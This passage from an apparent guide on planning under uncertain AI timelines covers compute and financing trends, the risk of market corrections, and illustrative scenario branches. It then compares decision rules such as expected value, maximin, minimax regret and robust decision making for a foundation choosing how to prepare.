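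| Cash from those companies' operations | 1.23 times | Mid-2023 to early 2026 |

Training can take a larger share of a developer's computing power, up to 100%. The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together had 15–20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's supply tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. For them to keep quadrupling it after that, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

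Spending can also grow faster than cash, but then companies have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings. Epoch AI projected from the trend up to early 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations around the third quarter of 2026. If both trends continued, spending would be nearly twice that cash two years later.

Analysts don't expect that to happen. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and a forecast $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying near that level until 2030. According to Epoch AI, growth in new computing capacity has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023 to 2.5-fold since.

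AI progress would continue if spending stayed flat, because companies would still add chips every year, and each year's chips provide about 30% more computing power for the same money. Suppose spending levels off after 2027, and that year's new chips make up 60% of the world's AI computing power, as they would if additions had been growing 2.5-fold a year. Total computing power would still roughly quadruple over the next three years, compared with 27-fold growth at the 2025 pace. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect AI progress to stall in 2029.

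The slowdown should also be gradual. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between planning a project and using it. Developers can rent chips almost at once, but a data centre takes one to two years to build and a new chip factory takes four to five. Investors prefer to build in stages and see what each stage earns. If earlier trends continued, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster of chips around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

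Todd estimated how long new models would be delayed if computing power and algorithmic efficiency grew more slowly. The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took two and a half years. An equally large one would take more than fourteen years if growth fell from threefold a year to 50%. That figure is right if computing power and efficiency together grow by 50% a year, but if each grows by 50%, the improvement would take seven or eight years.

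There is good evidence that growth will slow, but it doesn't show that 2030 will be a sharp turning point. Todd accepts that hybrid scenarios are possible, such as a conflict over Taiwan that delays AGI into the early 2030s. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours (2025) points out that a recession, a pandemic or a war between great powers could start the slowdown sooner. But companies have already found the hundreds of billions of dollars that looked like a distant limit in early 2025, although they spread the money over many data centres.

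### Why slower progress gives a long tail

The earlier example assumed a 10% chance of AGI in each of the next five years and 3% in each year after that. This gives a 41% chance of AGI within five years (1 − 0.9⁵), rising slowly to 63% by year twenty and 72% by year thirty. The AI Futures Project expects a similar long tail in its forecasts, because slower growth in computing power and human labour spreads the later probability over more years.

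A second peak requires the yearly chance to rise again. Suppose researchers find a new method in year fifteen that raises the yearly chance from 3% to 12%. The overall probability of arrival would then jump from 1.3% in year fifteen to 5.2% in year sixteen.

Nobody knows when such a discovery will come, though, which flattens the second peak. Suppose instead that from year six onwards, each year without AGI has a 5% chance of producing the new method, which raises the yearly chance of AGI to 12% from the following year. The overall probability that AGI arrives in a given year then falls from 6.6% in year five to 1.8% in year six, and rises only to 2.3% in year twelve before falling again. A forecaster who expects a clear second peak therefore needs a reason to expect the new method at a particular time.

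In Todd's curve, the yearly chance of arrival rises until about 2027 and then declines, perhaps to a tenth of its 2025 level by the mid-2030s. The argument is a reason to plan separately for early arrival and for a long period of slower progress, even though the curve has only one peak.

### How debts split outcomes

Debts can turn a small difference in revenue into a large difference in outcome. Suppose a company owes 100 next year and has no other costs. Its forecast revenue follows a bell curve with a mean of 110 and a standard deviation of 30. The company falls short if revenue is below 100, which is a third of a standard deviation under the mean and has a 37% chance of happening.

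The revenue forecast has a single peak at 110, but the company either survives or fails. If revenue is 101, shareholders keep a small surplus and a company that may earn far more later. If it is 99, they could lose everything, especially if customers leave and lenders sell the equipment in a hurry. The size of the debt matters as much as the uncertainty about AI. The company would fail 16% of the time if it owed 80, but only 2% of the time if it owed 50.

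An industry can split in the same way if its companies depend on the same customers. If ten of these companies had independent revenues, three or four would typically fail, and the chance that seven or more failed would be about 4%. If their revenues always rose and fell together, there would be a 37% chance that all ten failed and a 63% chance that none did. Real AI companies are somewhere between these extremes.

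Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes real obligations of this kind. Investors lent nearly $50 billion for chips and data centres that Anthropic will use, under a plan Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Separate companies borrowed the money and will repay it mainly from rent. Anthropic has committed to lease the chips for five years. If it stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom would cover losses of up to $29 billion on the chip debt. Google has promised similar support for the data centres in case Fluidstack, which rents them on Anthropic's behalf, stops paying.

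This support makes the loans safer but also ties the companies together. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom and Google would have to pay just as they lost an important customer. Lenders charge 5.75% on most of the chip debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5% on the part it doesn't, although that part is also repaid last.

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, so it was much further from failure than when it made the plan. Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. Smaller firms are more vulnerable. According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), CoreWeave and Nebius lost at least half their market value between 6 October and the sell-off of 5 November. If debts cause a correction, it could well start with companies like these while the hyperscalers remain profitable.

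### How a correction would slow AI

Slow progress and a correction can each cause the other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warns in *‘We could hit a wall’* (2026) that AI research could meet an unforeseen difficulty, and that a financial crash could follow because many investors expect progress to continue at its present pace. In Todd's account of how this might happen, the leading models stop improving, and within a year or two competitors release free versions that are almost as good. Profit margins then collapse, and developers find it harder to pay for the next generation.

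If the correction came first, it would take some time to affect AI itself:

1. Share prices fall and lenders ask for higher interest rates. Companies that depend on new loans run short of money before those with profitable businesses do.
2. Companies cancel data centres they have not started, but finish many of those they are already building.
3. Computing power keeps growing for perhaps two years as these data centres open. After that, it grows more slowly.
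4. Developers run fewer large experiments, train smaller models than they had planned and hire fewer researchers, so capabilities improve more slowly.

In an online exchange with Todd, one reader feared a downward spiral in which lower investment led to weaker AI and then to even lower investment. Todd replied that past spending had secured much of the growth in computing power over the next couple of years, and that advances in that time might bring investors back. The reader then thought a severe spiral less likely. Todd also pointed out that share prices can crash without investment falling much, but thought this was becoming less likely as companies paid for more of their computing power with debt.

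The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 could use 200 to 400 times as much computing power as those in use when it appeared. It guesses that a burst bubble might reduce this by up to a factor of three. At the projected growth rate, a threefold shortfall is a delay of a year or a little more. If growth stayed slow after the crash, the delay would keep lengthening.

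A construction pause can slow AI even when money is plentiful. If builders lost the full 30% of 2028 capacity in UBS's estimate but returned to their planned pace in 2029, they would make up the loss in about three and a half months. If the cut were permanent and construction would otherwise have stayed flat, they would need about 17 months for each planned year of work. The estimate covers only the United States, and companies could build some of the lost capacity elsewhere.

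Much would continue after a correction. Existing chips would still work, and if their owners went bankrupt, other companies could buy them cheaply. Researchers would keep making algorithms more efficient, though with fewer experiments. The hyperscalers would still earn money from advertising, shopping and ordinary computing. Other countries would also keep developing AI. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that an American bust could speed up China's rise, so a planner shouldn't assume that it would slow every country equally.

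### What happened in earlier busts

The dot-com crash shows that a technology can succeed after its investors lose heavily. The Nasdaq Composite fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, points out that the crash removed companies without workable businesses, while Google and Microsoft went on to use the internet to dominate the economy. Telecommunications companies had laid more fibre-optic cable than they needed, and people used it for decades. AI chips become outdated much faster, so surplus chips would be less useful to later users.

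Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the 1980s, as funders lost confidence in the technology. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) calls these busts "AI winters". In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI had failed to live up to its promises, and the government cut most of its support. The American military also reduced its funding. In the 1980s, companies bought "expert systems", programs that applied rules written down by specialists. Many were expensive to maintain and failed in unfamiliar cases. The market for the special computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, once ordinary machines could do the same work for less. AI research continued through both winters, but with less money and fewer people.

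Demand for AI today looks more like demand for the internet in 2000 than demand for expert systems in 1987. More than a billion people use AI, and the leading developers' revenue is still growing fast. But the reader in Todd's exchange argued that a bust would slow AI more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet, because AI has improved through exponential growth in spending and staff. After a correction, people would probably keep using AI widely, but it could improve much more slowly than before.

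Large falls in share prices don't always lead to a bust. Todd wrote in *AI stocks could crash* (2024) that Nvidia's shares fell by more than half in 2018 and by 60% in 2022. AI kept improving after both falls, and OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022.

The cause of a market fall matters too. *If an AI financial bubble popped*, another forum post, lists possible causes that have little to do with when AGI will arrive, such as trouble in Taiwan or one struggling company giving up on language models. In *AI rout brewing before Democrats won US mid-terms* (Mawson, 2026), analysts blame the recent falls partly on borrowing costs, depreciation and companies spending more cash than they earn. These problems could force companies to build less even if their models were improving quickly.

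### How forecasts move investment

Forecasts of AI progress can change its pace. Forecasts of early dates attract money and talented people, which may speed up progress, while forecasts of late dates may discourage both. Sarma and colleagues compare this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Chip makers began to plan around the two-year pace because they expected their rivals to keep it up.

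When a company has large debts, lenders' fear that it will fail can make failure more likely in the same way. The company that owes 100 has a 37% chance of failing if its lenders stay calm. If they become nervous and raise its interest costs until it owes 110, that chance rises to 50%, even though its products and customers haven't changed. If they then raise its costs again because of the higher risk, failure becomes more likely still. Similar companies could therefore have very different outcomes depending on what their lenders expect.

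Optimism can also provoke opposition, because forecasts with early dates encourage companies to build data centres. In an exit poll that Mawson cites, 56% of American voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The prospect of construction pauses after that election made investors less willing to fund more building.

A planner should therefore be careful about treating forecasts and capital spending as separate evidence. If a company spends heavily because it has read that AGI will come by 2030, its spending adds little to the case for that date. Believing in a method and funding it also doesn't guarantee that it will work, as many investors in expert systems found.

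### Four branches with probabilities

AI can advance quickly or slowly, with or without a market correction, so the simplest useful set has four branches. In the fast branches, transformative AI arrives within five years. A correction counts only if it comes within the same five years. The probabilities below are illustrative, not a forecast, and they stay the same in every later example.

| | Funding intact | Correction | Total |
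|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 10% | 35% |
| Slow | 39% | 26% | 65% |
| Total | 64% | 36% | 100% |

The 35% chance of the fast branch is between Ord's estimate of about one in five and the even odds that Todd gave in 2025 for an easier threshold. Each branch would put a planner in a different position:

- Fast with funding intact: AI soon transforms the economy, and the companies that built it have plenty of money.
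- Fast with a correction: many AI companies fail or shrink, but the survivors, or developers in another country, reach transformative AI anyway. The crash could also come afterwards, if competition passes the gains to customers.
- Slow with funding intact: AI improves steadily and earns enough to satisfy most investors, but doesn't transform civilisation within five years.
- Slow with a correction: AI disappoints investors, or their money runs out first, and the technology then improves more slowly.

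In each column, the chance of the fast branch is its entry divided by the column total. If funding stays intact, that is 25 / (25 + 39) = 25/64, or 39%. If there is a correction, it is 10 / (10 + 26) = 10/36, or 28%. A correction therefore makes transformative AI within five years less likely but does not rule it out.

A delayed effect on computing power could produce a gap of this size. A 39% chance over five years is equivalent to a constant chance of about 9.4% a year. Suppose a correction comes immediately, but the yearly chance stays at 9.4% for two years while companies open data centres already under construction. If the chance then falls to 4.2% a year, the total over five years is 28%.

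Some of the gap should exist because slow progress can also cause a correction. In the table, a correction happens 40% of the time in the slow branch and 29% of the time in the fast one. A government that prevented a crash by rescuing AI companies would therefore probably raise the chance of the fast branch by less than the full 11 points. The rescue would keep the companies funded but wouldn't fix whatever technical problem had disappointed investors.

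The branch that combines fast progress with a correction is easy to overlook and could be the hardest to prepare for. *What happens if we have another AI winter*, a forum post, repeats Todd's warnings that the wealth of many AI safety funders rises and falls with AI shares, and that after a crash the public may dismiss anyone who warned about AI as an alarmist. If transformative AI arrived soon afterwards, money and attention for safety would both be scarce.

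### Common mistakes in choosing branches

People who say that AI will bring either "transformation or a crash" usually have two of the four branches in mind: fast progress with funding intact, and slow progress with a correction. In the table, these have probabilities of 25% and 26%, which add up to only 51%. A planner who considered only these two would rescale their probabilities to 49% and 51%, and so would plan for almost even odds of fast progress instead of 35%. The planner would also be unprepared for a crash followed by transformative AI.

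Planners may also be tempted to leave out dull outcomes. The most likely branch in the table is slow progress with funding intact, in which AI keeps improving and investors earn ordinary returns. Few people write essays about this future, although most of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth close to its usual rate. Some outcomes also fall near the line between branches. AI that arrives in year six belongs to the slow branch, but a planner would face much the same problems as if it had arrived in year five. A plan that works for only one of those years depends too much on where the planner drew the line.

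Adding details to a story about the future makes it easier to imagine but less likely. Suppose a tenth of market corrections would begin with a war over Taiwan, and half of those would end with a government taking over the leading AI companies. The whole story then has a probability of 1.8%, compared with 36% for a correction of any kind. The story may be worth a contingency plan, but it shouldn't stand in for all corrections, most of which would begin and end differently.

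Sarma and colleagues advise planners to spend less time debating exact probabilities and to focus on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially those nobody has prepared for. This is good advice for finding gaps in a plan, but less suitable for choosing the whole set of branches. A future that demands little of planners would rarely meet these criteria, yet the least demanding branch in the table is also the most likely.

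## Choosing a plan

Suppose a foundation has a fixed sum to spend on preparing for transformative AI, and its board is choosing between three plans:

- Sprint spends almost all the money within two years on work that helps most if transformative AI comes soon, such as emergency planning and grants to teams that already exist.
- Build pays for things that take many years to bear fruit, such as new research institutes and training for people early in their careers.
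- Staged starts some of both kinds of work and keeps the rest of the money until the board has better evidence.

The table gives each plan's yield in points.

| Plan | Fast | Slow, funding intact | Slow, correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| Build | 10 | 80 | 70 |
| Staged | 60 | 60 | 50 |

The board values every point equally, so a rise from 10 to 20 matters as much as a rise from 80 to 90. The numbers are illustrative, and later examples use the same ones. In the slow branch, a correction lowers every plan's yield because other donors have less money to add. For simplicity, the fast column combines arrival with and without a correction. If a correction halved Sprint's yield in the fast branch, Sprint would average about 86 there instead of 100.

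### Break-even probabilities

A plan's expected value is the average of its yields, weighted by their probabilities. Call the chance of the fast branch p. In the illustrative probabilities for the four branches, funding stays intact in 60% of the slow branch and a correction comes in the other 40%. Keeping that split fixed gives:

- Sprint: 100p + (1 − p)(0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 10) = 22 + 78p
- Build: 10p + (1 − p)(0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 70) = 76 − 66p
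- Staged: 60p + (1 − p)(0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 50) = 56 + 4p

| Chance of the fast branch | Sprint | Build | Staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.8 | 69.4 | 56.4 |
| 20% | 37.6 | 62.8 | 56.8 |
| 35% | 49.3 | 52.9 | 57.4 |
| 50% | 61.0 | 43.0 | 58.0 |
| 60% | 68.8 | 36.4 | 58.4 |

The break-even probability of two plans is the value of p at which their expected values are equal. Build and Staged break even when 76 − 66p = 56 + 4p, so p = 20/70, or about 29%. Staged and Sprint break even when p = 34/74, or about 46%. Build is therefore the best plan below 29%, Staged between 29% and 46%, and Sprint above 46%.

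Staged does better than splitting the money between Sprint and Build. If the foundation gave half to each, and each half did half as much good as the full amount would, the yields would be 55, 55 and 40. The expected value of that mixture is the average of the two plans' expected values, so it is never higher than both. Staged yields at least five points more than the mixture in every column because the board can move its reserve once the evidence improves. Without that advantage, Staged would not be the best plan at any value of p.

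Why should a board that will make this choice only once care about an average? Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the old answer, that expected values win in the long run, has lost some of its popularity. The more common defence today starts from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It shows that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions will choose as if maximising an expected value:

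- Completeness: they can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a coin toss between A and some prize to a coin toss between B and the same prize.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but the theorem applies to gambles with known odds. The encyclopedia lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory, and that challenge matters most here because forecasters can't agree on the odds of early arrival.

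### Why a plan for the likeliest case can fail

Planners often choose the best plan for the most likely future, or for the median arrival date, which can lead them to a plan with a lower expected value. In the illustrative probabilities, slow progress with funding intact is the most likely of the three columns, at 39%, and the median arrival date also falls in the slow branch. A board using either method would choose Build, which yields 80 in that column. But Build's expected value is 52.9, against 57.4 for Staged, because Build has a 35% chance of yielding just 10.

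The Staged plan isn't the best one for any single future, so a board that starts by picking one future will never choose it, however uncertain that future is.

A less likely branch can also matter more to the decision than a likelier one. If p is 48%, the slow branch is still more likely than the fast one, but Sprint has the highest expected value, 59.4, because it gains more in the fast branch than it loses elsewhere. Planning for the median date can also be a mistake. In the equal mixture of forecasts centred on 2030 and 2045, work timed for the median date, mid-2037, would be too late if the first forecaster was right and about seven years early if the second was.

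### Different timelines, same plan

A board member who gives the fast branch a 30% chance and one who gives it 45% should both choose Staged, so their disagreement about timelines doesn't affect the decision.

Members who prefer different plans may be able to compromise without losing much. Someone who puts p at 20%, as Ord roughly does, prefers Build, and someone who puts it at 50% prefers Sprint. If they settle on Staged, the first person expects to lose 6 points and the second expects to lose 3. The first would expect to lose 25 points if the board chose Sprint, and the second would expect to lose 18 if it chose Build.

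People with the same timeline can also want different plans. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept identical forecasts may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Suppose two board members both put p at 35%, but one values Sprint's yield in the fast branch at more than about 123 points instead of the table's 100. For that member, Sprint becomes the better choice. More forecasting wouldn't resolve their disagreement, which is about what the foundation can achieve and how much it matters.

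### Choosing by the best and worst cases

If the board can't agree on p at all, it might give every possibility the same probability. *Decision rules when the agent is ignorant of all probabilities* objects that the result depends on how the planner divides up the possibilities. If each of the three columns gets a probability of one third, Staged has the highest expected value, 56.7. If the board instead divides the future into fast and slow branches and gives each a half, Sprint has the highest, 61, even though the board has learned nothing new about AI.

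Other rules don't use probabilities. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor examined which basic principles several of these rules satisfy. The simplest rule, maximin, is to choose the plan with the best worst case. Sprint and Build could each yield as little as 10, while Staged always yields at least 50, so the board would choose Staged.

One reason to use maximin is that some results may be intolerable. If the foundation would have to close after any yield below 40, for example, Staged would be the only safe plan. This is a better reason than the one from game theory. According to *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, Abraham Wald adapted maximin from John von Neumann's work on games. A player who faces a clever opponent should expect the worst, because the opponent will try to bring it about. Wald applied this idea to uncertainty by treating nature as the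 opponent, but choosing Build won't make AI arrive early.

The main objection to maximin is that a tiny improvement in the worst case outweighs any loss elsewhere. A plan that yielded 51 in every column would beat Staged, although it would score nine points lower in two columns and only one point higher in the third. The choice also depends heavily on which disasters the board includes. If the board added a column for a war in which every plan yields 0, all three plans would have the same worst case and maximin would rank them equally.

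In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed taking the best case into account as well. The planner chooses a weight, α, between 0 and 1, and gives each plan a score:

score = α × best yield + (1 − α) × worst yield

With α at 0, this is maximin, and with α at 1, only the best case counts. Sprint scores 10 + 90α, Build scores 10 + 70α and Staged scores 50 + 10α. Staged scores highest if α is below one half, Sprint scores highest if it is above one half, and Build does not score highest at any α.

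The rule is appealing because it lets planners be cautious without being completely pessimistic. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend an optimistic approach for people exposed to large gains, such as those who work with intellectual property or social networks. A foundation whose grants occasionally do an enormous amount of good might fit that description too. But any particular α is hard to justify. If one board member argues for 0.6 because they want Sprint and another argues for 0.4 because they want Staged, no evidence about AI would show which of them was right.

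The rule also ignores everything between the extremes. Sprint would get the same score if its yield in the middle column were 100 instead of 30. That seems absurd, but *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains how Hurwicz derived it from principles that sound harmless. The argument runs as follows for three columns:

1. Compare a plan that yields 10, 10 and 100 with one that yields 100, 100 and 10.
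2. Neither plan's yield changes between the first two columns, so merging those columns shouldn't affect the comparison. The plans now yield 10 and 100, and 100 and 10.
3. If the planner has no idea which column is likelier, it doesn't matter which one holds the 100. The two plans are therefore equally good.
4. For the same reason, a plan that yields 100, 100 and 10 is as good as one that yields 10, 100 and 100. So 10, 10 and 100 must be as good as 10, 100 and 100.
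5. A plan that yields 10, 30 and 100 is at least as good as 10, 10 and 100, and no better than 10, 100 and 100. Since those are equally good, the 30 makes no difference.

Yet a plan that yields 10, 100 and 100 is surely better than one that yields 10, 10 and 100, because it does as well in two columns and much better in the other. Anyone who accepts that as a principle must reject the conclusion of step 4, and so must reject one of the principles behind it. The easiest to reject is the assumption that the planner knows nothing about which column is more likely. A board that merges two columns may not know the exact probabilities, but it does know that the merged column is at least as likely as either of its parts.

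### Minimax regret

A plan's regret in a branch is the gap between its yield there and the yield of the best plan for that branch. Under minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, the planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. The highest yields in the foundation's three columns are 100, 80 and 70, so the regrets are:

| Plan | Fast | Slow, funding intact | Slow, correction | Largest regret |
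|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Build | 90 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Staged | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The board would choose Staged. Unlike maximin, this rule does not count losses that no plan could have prevented. Adding a war scenario in which every plan yields 0 would create a column of zeros and leave the choice unchanged.

TU Delft suggests that minimax regret suits elected politicians, who may have to justify their decisions afterwards, and notes that policy analysts at RAND often use it. A minister who prepared only for late arrival would struggle to explain a regret of 90 to an inquiry. Having chosen Staged, the minister could say that no other plan on offer would have done more than 40 points better, whatever happened.

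But regret depends on which plans are on offer. Suppose someone proposes a fourth plan, Gamble, which borrows heavily to pay for early preparations and yields 150 in the fast branch and −30 in each slow column. The highest yield in the fast branch is now 150, so the other plans' regrets there rise by 50:

| Plan | Fast | Slow, funding intact | Slow, correction | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
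| Sprint | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Build | 140 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Staged | 90 | 20 | 20 | 90 |
| Gamble | 0 | 110 | 100 | 110 |

Under minimax regret, adding Gamble would make the board switch from Staged to Sprint, even though it wouldn't choose Gamble and the payoffs of Sprint and Staged are unchanged. Build affects the choice in the same way. If Sprint and Staged were the only plans, each would have a largest regret of 40 and the board would have no reason to prefer either. Comparing expected values avoids this problem. With p at 35%, Gamble's expected value is 33, so Staged still has the highest expected value after Gamble is added.

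The switch lets anyone who wants Sprint get it by putting a reckless plan on the agenda. That is a problem even if critics would ask why the board turned down a plan that could have yielded 150. To prevent it, a board that uses minimax regret should agree on which plans it would seriously consider before anyone calculates the regrets.

Toby Ord argues in 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong* that fear of regret puts people off long projects that are worth doing. His example is a book that takes about five years to have its effect. An author who had finished the manuscript when transformative AI arrived would feel terrible about the wasted years, but Ord notes that no textbook on rationality tells people to base decisions on whether they might feel like a "chump". He puts the chance of AI arriving that early at about one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise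 have. If the best short project is worth much less than that, the author should write the book.

Ord is right that minimax regret can mislead a planner who has probabilities. Textbooks teach it mainly for cases in which nobody can supply them. Suppose the book yields 100 if AI comes late and 0 if it comes early, while a short project yields 55 either way. The book's largest regret is 55 and the short project's is 45, so minimax regret selects the short project. But if the chance of early arrival is 20%, the book has an expected value of 80, and choosing the short project gives up nearly a third of that value.

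People easily imagine the regret of having wasted five years, but seldom the regret of having passed up a much better project. Minimax regret counts both, unlike the fear that Ord describes. If the short project yielded only 10, its largest regret would be 90 and the book's would be 10, so minimax regret would favour the book as strongly as Ord does. A table of regrets could therefore help people who worry about only one of the two.

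### Using a range of probabilities

The board may know too little to settle on a single value of p but enough to rule out some values. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Daniel Ellsberg notes that there was always much scepticism about whether Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty affects behaviour. His best-known example suggests that it does.

People seem to prefer bets whose odds they know. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black can justify both choices, because the first implies a probability below one third and the second implies one above it.

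Those choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle means that if two options give the same result when some event doesn't happen, the choice between them should depend only on what they give when it does. In each pair of bets, drawing a yellow ball gives the same result whichever bet the person makes, so yellow shouldn't affect the choice. Anyone who prefers red to black should therefore also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow".

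In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler explained preferences like these with a decision rule. The decision-maker considers a range of possible probabilities, calculates each option's expected value under all of them, and chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the urn example, the rule chooses red over black because red always has a one-third chance of winning, while black's chance could be as low as zero. It also chooses "black or yellow", which always has a two-thirds chance, over "red or yellow", whose chance could be as low as one third.

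Suppose the foundation's board agrees only that p is between 10% and 60%. Within that range, Sprint's expected value could be as low as 29.8 (if p is 10%) and Build's as low as 36.4 (if p is 60%). Staged's expected value never falls below 56.4, so the board would choose Staged.

This rule uses whatever the board knows, and the exact range often doesn't matter. The board would still choose Staged with any range that began below 46% and ended above about 30%. It would choose Build if it could agree that p was no higher than 25%, and Sprint if it could agree that p was at least 50%.

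However, the rule ranks each plan only by its expected value at the least favourable probability. Suppose another plan had an expected value of 56 at one end of the range and 90 at the other. Staged would still win by 0.4 points, although its own expected value never exceeds 58.4. The board also has to decide which probabilities to leave out of the range. Keeping every probability that some expert defends means a single extreme forecaster can decide the outcome, but dropping the extremes requires the board to judge how likely they are, which it hoped to avoid.

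A more technical objection is a 1988 proof by Peter Hammond, mentioned in the encyclopedia, that people who don't maximise expected utility must either be inconsistent over time or care about something other than consequences. An inconsistent board might decide today how to respond to some future news, then want to do something else when the news came. Defenders of other rules reply that their rules avoid this problem or that it is acceptable. A planner who intends to revise the plan as evidence comes in should check whether their rule has this problem.

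### Robust decision making

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for long-term policy problems such as water supply and climate change. Instead of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan, analysts start with possible plans and look for the conditions in which they fail. The usual steps are:

1. Agree on what the plan should achieve, which plans are available, which facts are uncertain, and how these are connected.
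2. Use a model to calculate how each plan performs in a wide range of futures, often thousands of them.
3. Search the results for the conditions in which a promising plan falls short.
4. Change the plan, or add new ones, to deal with those conditions, and test again.
5. Set out the remaining trade-offs for the people who have to decide.

Suppose the board wants an expected value of at least 50, and p could be anywhere from 10% to 60%. Staged meets this target over the whole range. Sprint meets it only if p is above about 36%, and Build only if p is below about 39%.

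The next step is to look for ways Staged could fail. Its yield of 60 in the fast branch depends on the foundation being able to shift its reserve quickly when transformative AI is near. If slow hiring and contracting cut that yield to 30, the plan's expected value would be 56 − 26p, and it would miss the board's aim whenever p was above 23%. The board could respond by choosing partner organisations and agreeing on terms in advance. If that lowered the yield by three points in every column but kept the plan's speed, the expected value would be 53 + 4p and the plan would again meet the aim over the whole range.

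The method can improve the plans as well as rank them. People who disagree about p can still agree that slow hiring would ruin Staged, and can work to hire faster. They can also agree on preparations that would help in every branch. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments build technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination, all of which would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

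The result depends on what expected value the board considers good enough. Staged reaches 50 at every p from 10% to 60%, but if the board wanted 60, Staged would fall short across that whole range. Build would pass if p was below 24%, and Sprint if it was above 49%. The result also depends on which futures analysts include, because leaving one out amounts to giving it no weight. Analysts can vary the target and the set of futures and report whether the recommendation changes, but choosing them still requires judgment.

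A board that has a best guess for p can still use these rules to see how much expected value it would give up to protect against error. If it thinks p is 20%, Build has the highest expected value, 62.8. Choosing Staged would lower that by 6 points but avoid a one in five chance of a yield of only 10. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the board trusts its 20% estimate.

### Does underpreparing cost more than overpreparing?

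People who want to plan for early arrival often argue that it costs much more to be caught unprepared than to prepare too soon. Let U be the cost of having prepared for late arrival when AI comes early, and O the cost of having prepared for early arrival when AI comes late. With only these two plans to choose from, preparing for early arrival is better if pU is greater than (1 − p)O, which means:

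p > O / (O + U)

If overpreparing and underpreparing cost the same, preparing for a scenario is justified only when its probability, p, is above 50%. If underpreparing costs ten times as much as overpreparing, p needs to be only about 9%, and if it costs a hundred times as much, about 1%. Unequal costs can therefore justify preparing for an unlikely scenario, but the planner still has to weigh those costs against its probability.

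In the foundation's table, Build scores 90 points less than Sprint if AI comes early, and Sprint scores an average of 54 points less than Build if AI comes late. Underpreparing therefore loses more points, and Sprint beats Build on average once p, the probability that AI comes early, exceeds 37.5%. If the two losses were equal, the threshold would be 50%. But the argument leaves out Staged, which beats both until p reaches 46%. If p is 40%, someone who considered only Build and Sprint would choose Sprint and score on average over four points less than with Staged.

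Sarma and colleagues compare the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, developers might release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, regulation might be chaotic, and a country could fall behind rivals with better strategies. If it didn't arrive until 2050, the apparent downside of preparing would be having invested early in evaluation, skilled staff and monitoring, which would be useful anyway.

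But money spent on speculative scenarios can't go to present problems. Hasty regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hold back open-source developers and block useful defensive applications. It can also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result. These harms are spread out and slow to appear, so planners may underestimate them compared with a vivid disaster. Taken to extremes, the argument from unequal costs would justify almost any amount of precaution.

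Much of the disagreement is about how useful early preparations would be if AI came late. The case for them assumes they would keep most of their value. Sarma and colleagues also say experience suggests that plans for difficult scenarios often work well in easier ones. That isn't true of Sprint, which averages only 22 in the slow branch. If it averaged 50 there, it would be the best plan whenever p was above about 22%, compared with 46% in the original table. Anyone defending early preparation should therefore show which parts of it would still be useful in 2045.

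Overpreparing can also damage the credibility of the people who called for it. In the Forethought essay, Ord expects some of this in 2027, because many people heard of the *AI 2027* scenario and many media outlets presented it as a firm prediction. If the year passes without dramatic events, the public may dismiss later warnings. That harm would affect future preparations, so a comparison of this year's budgets would leave it out.

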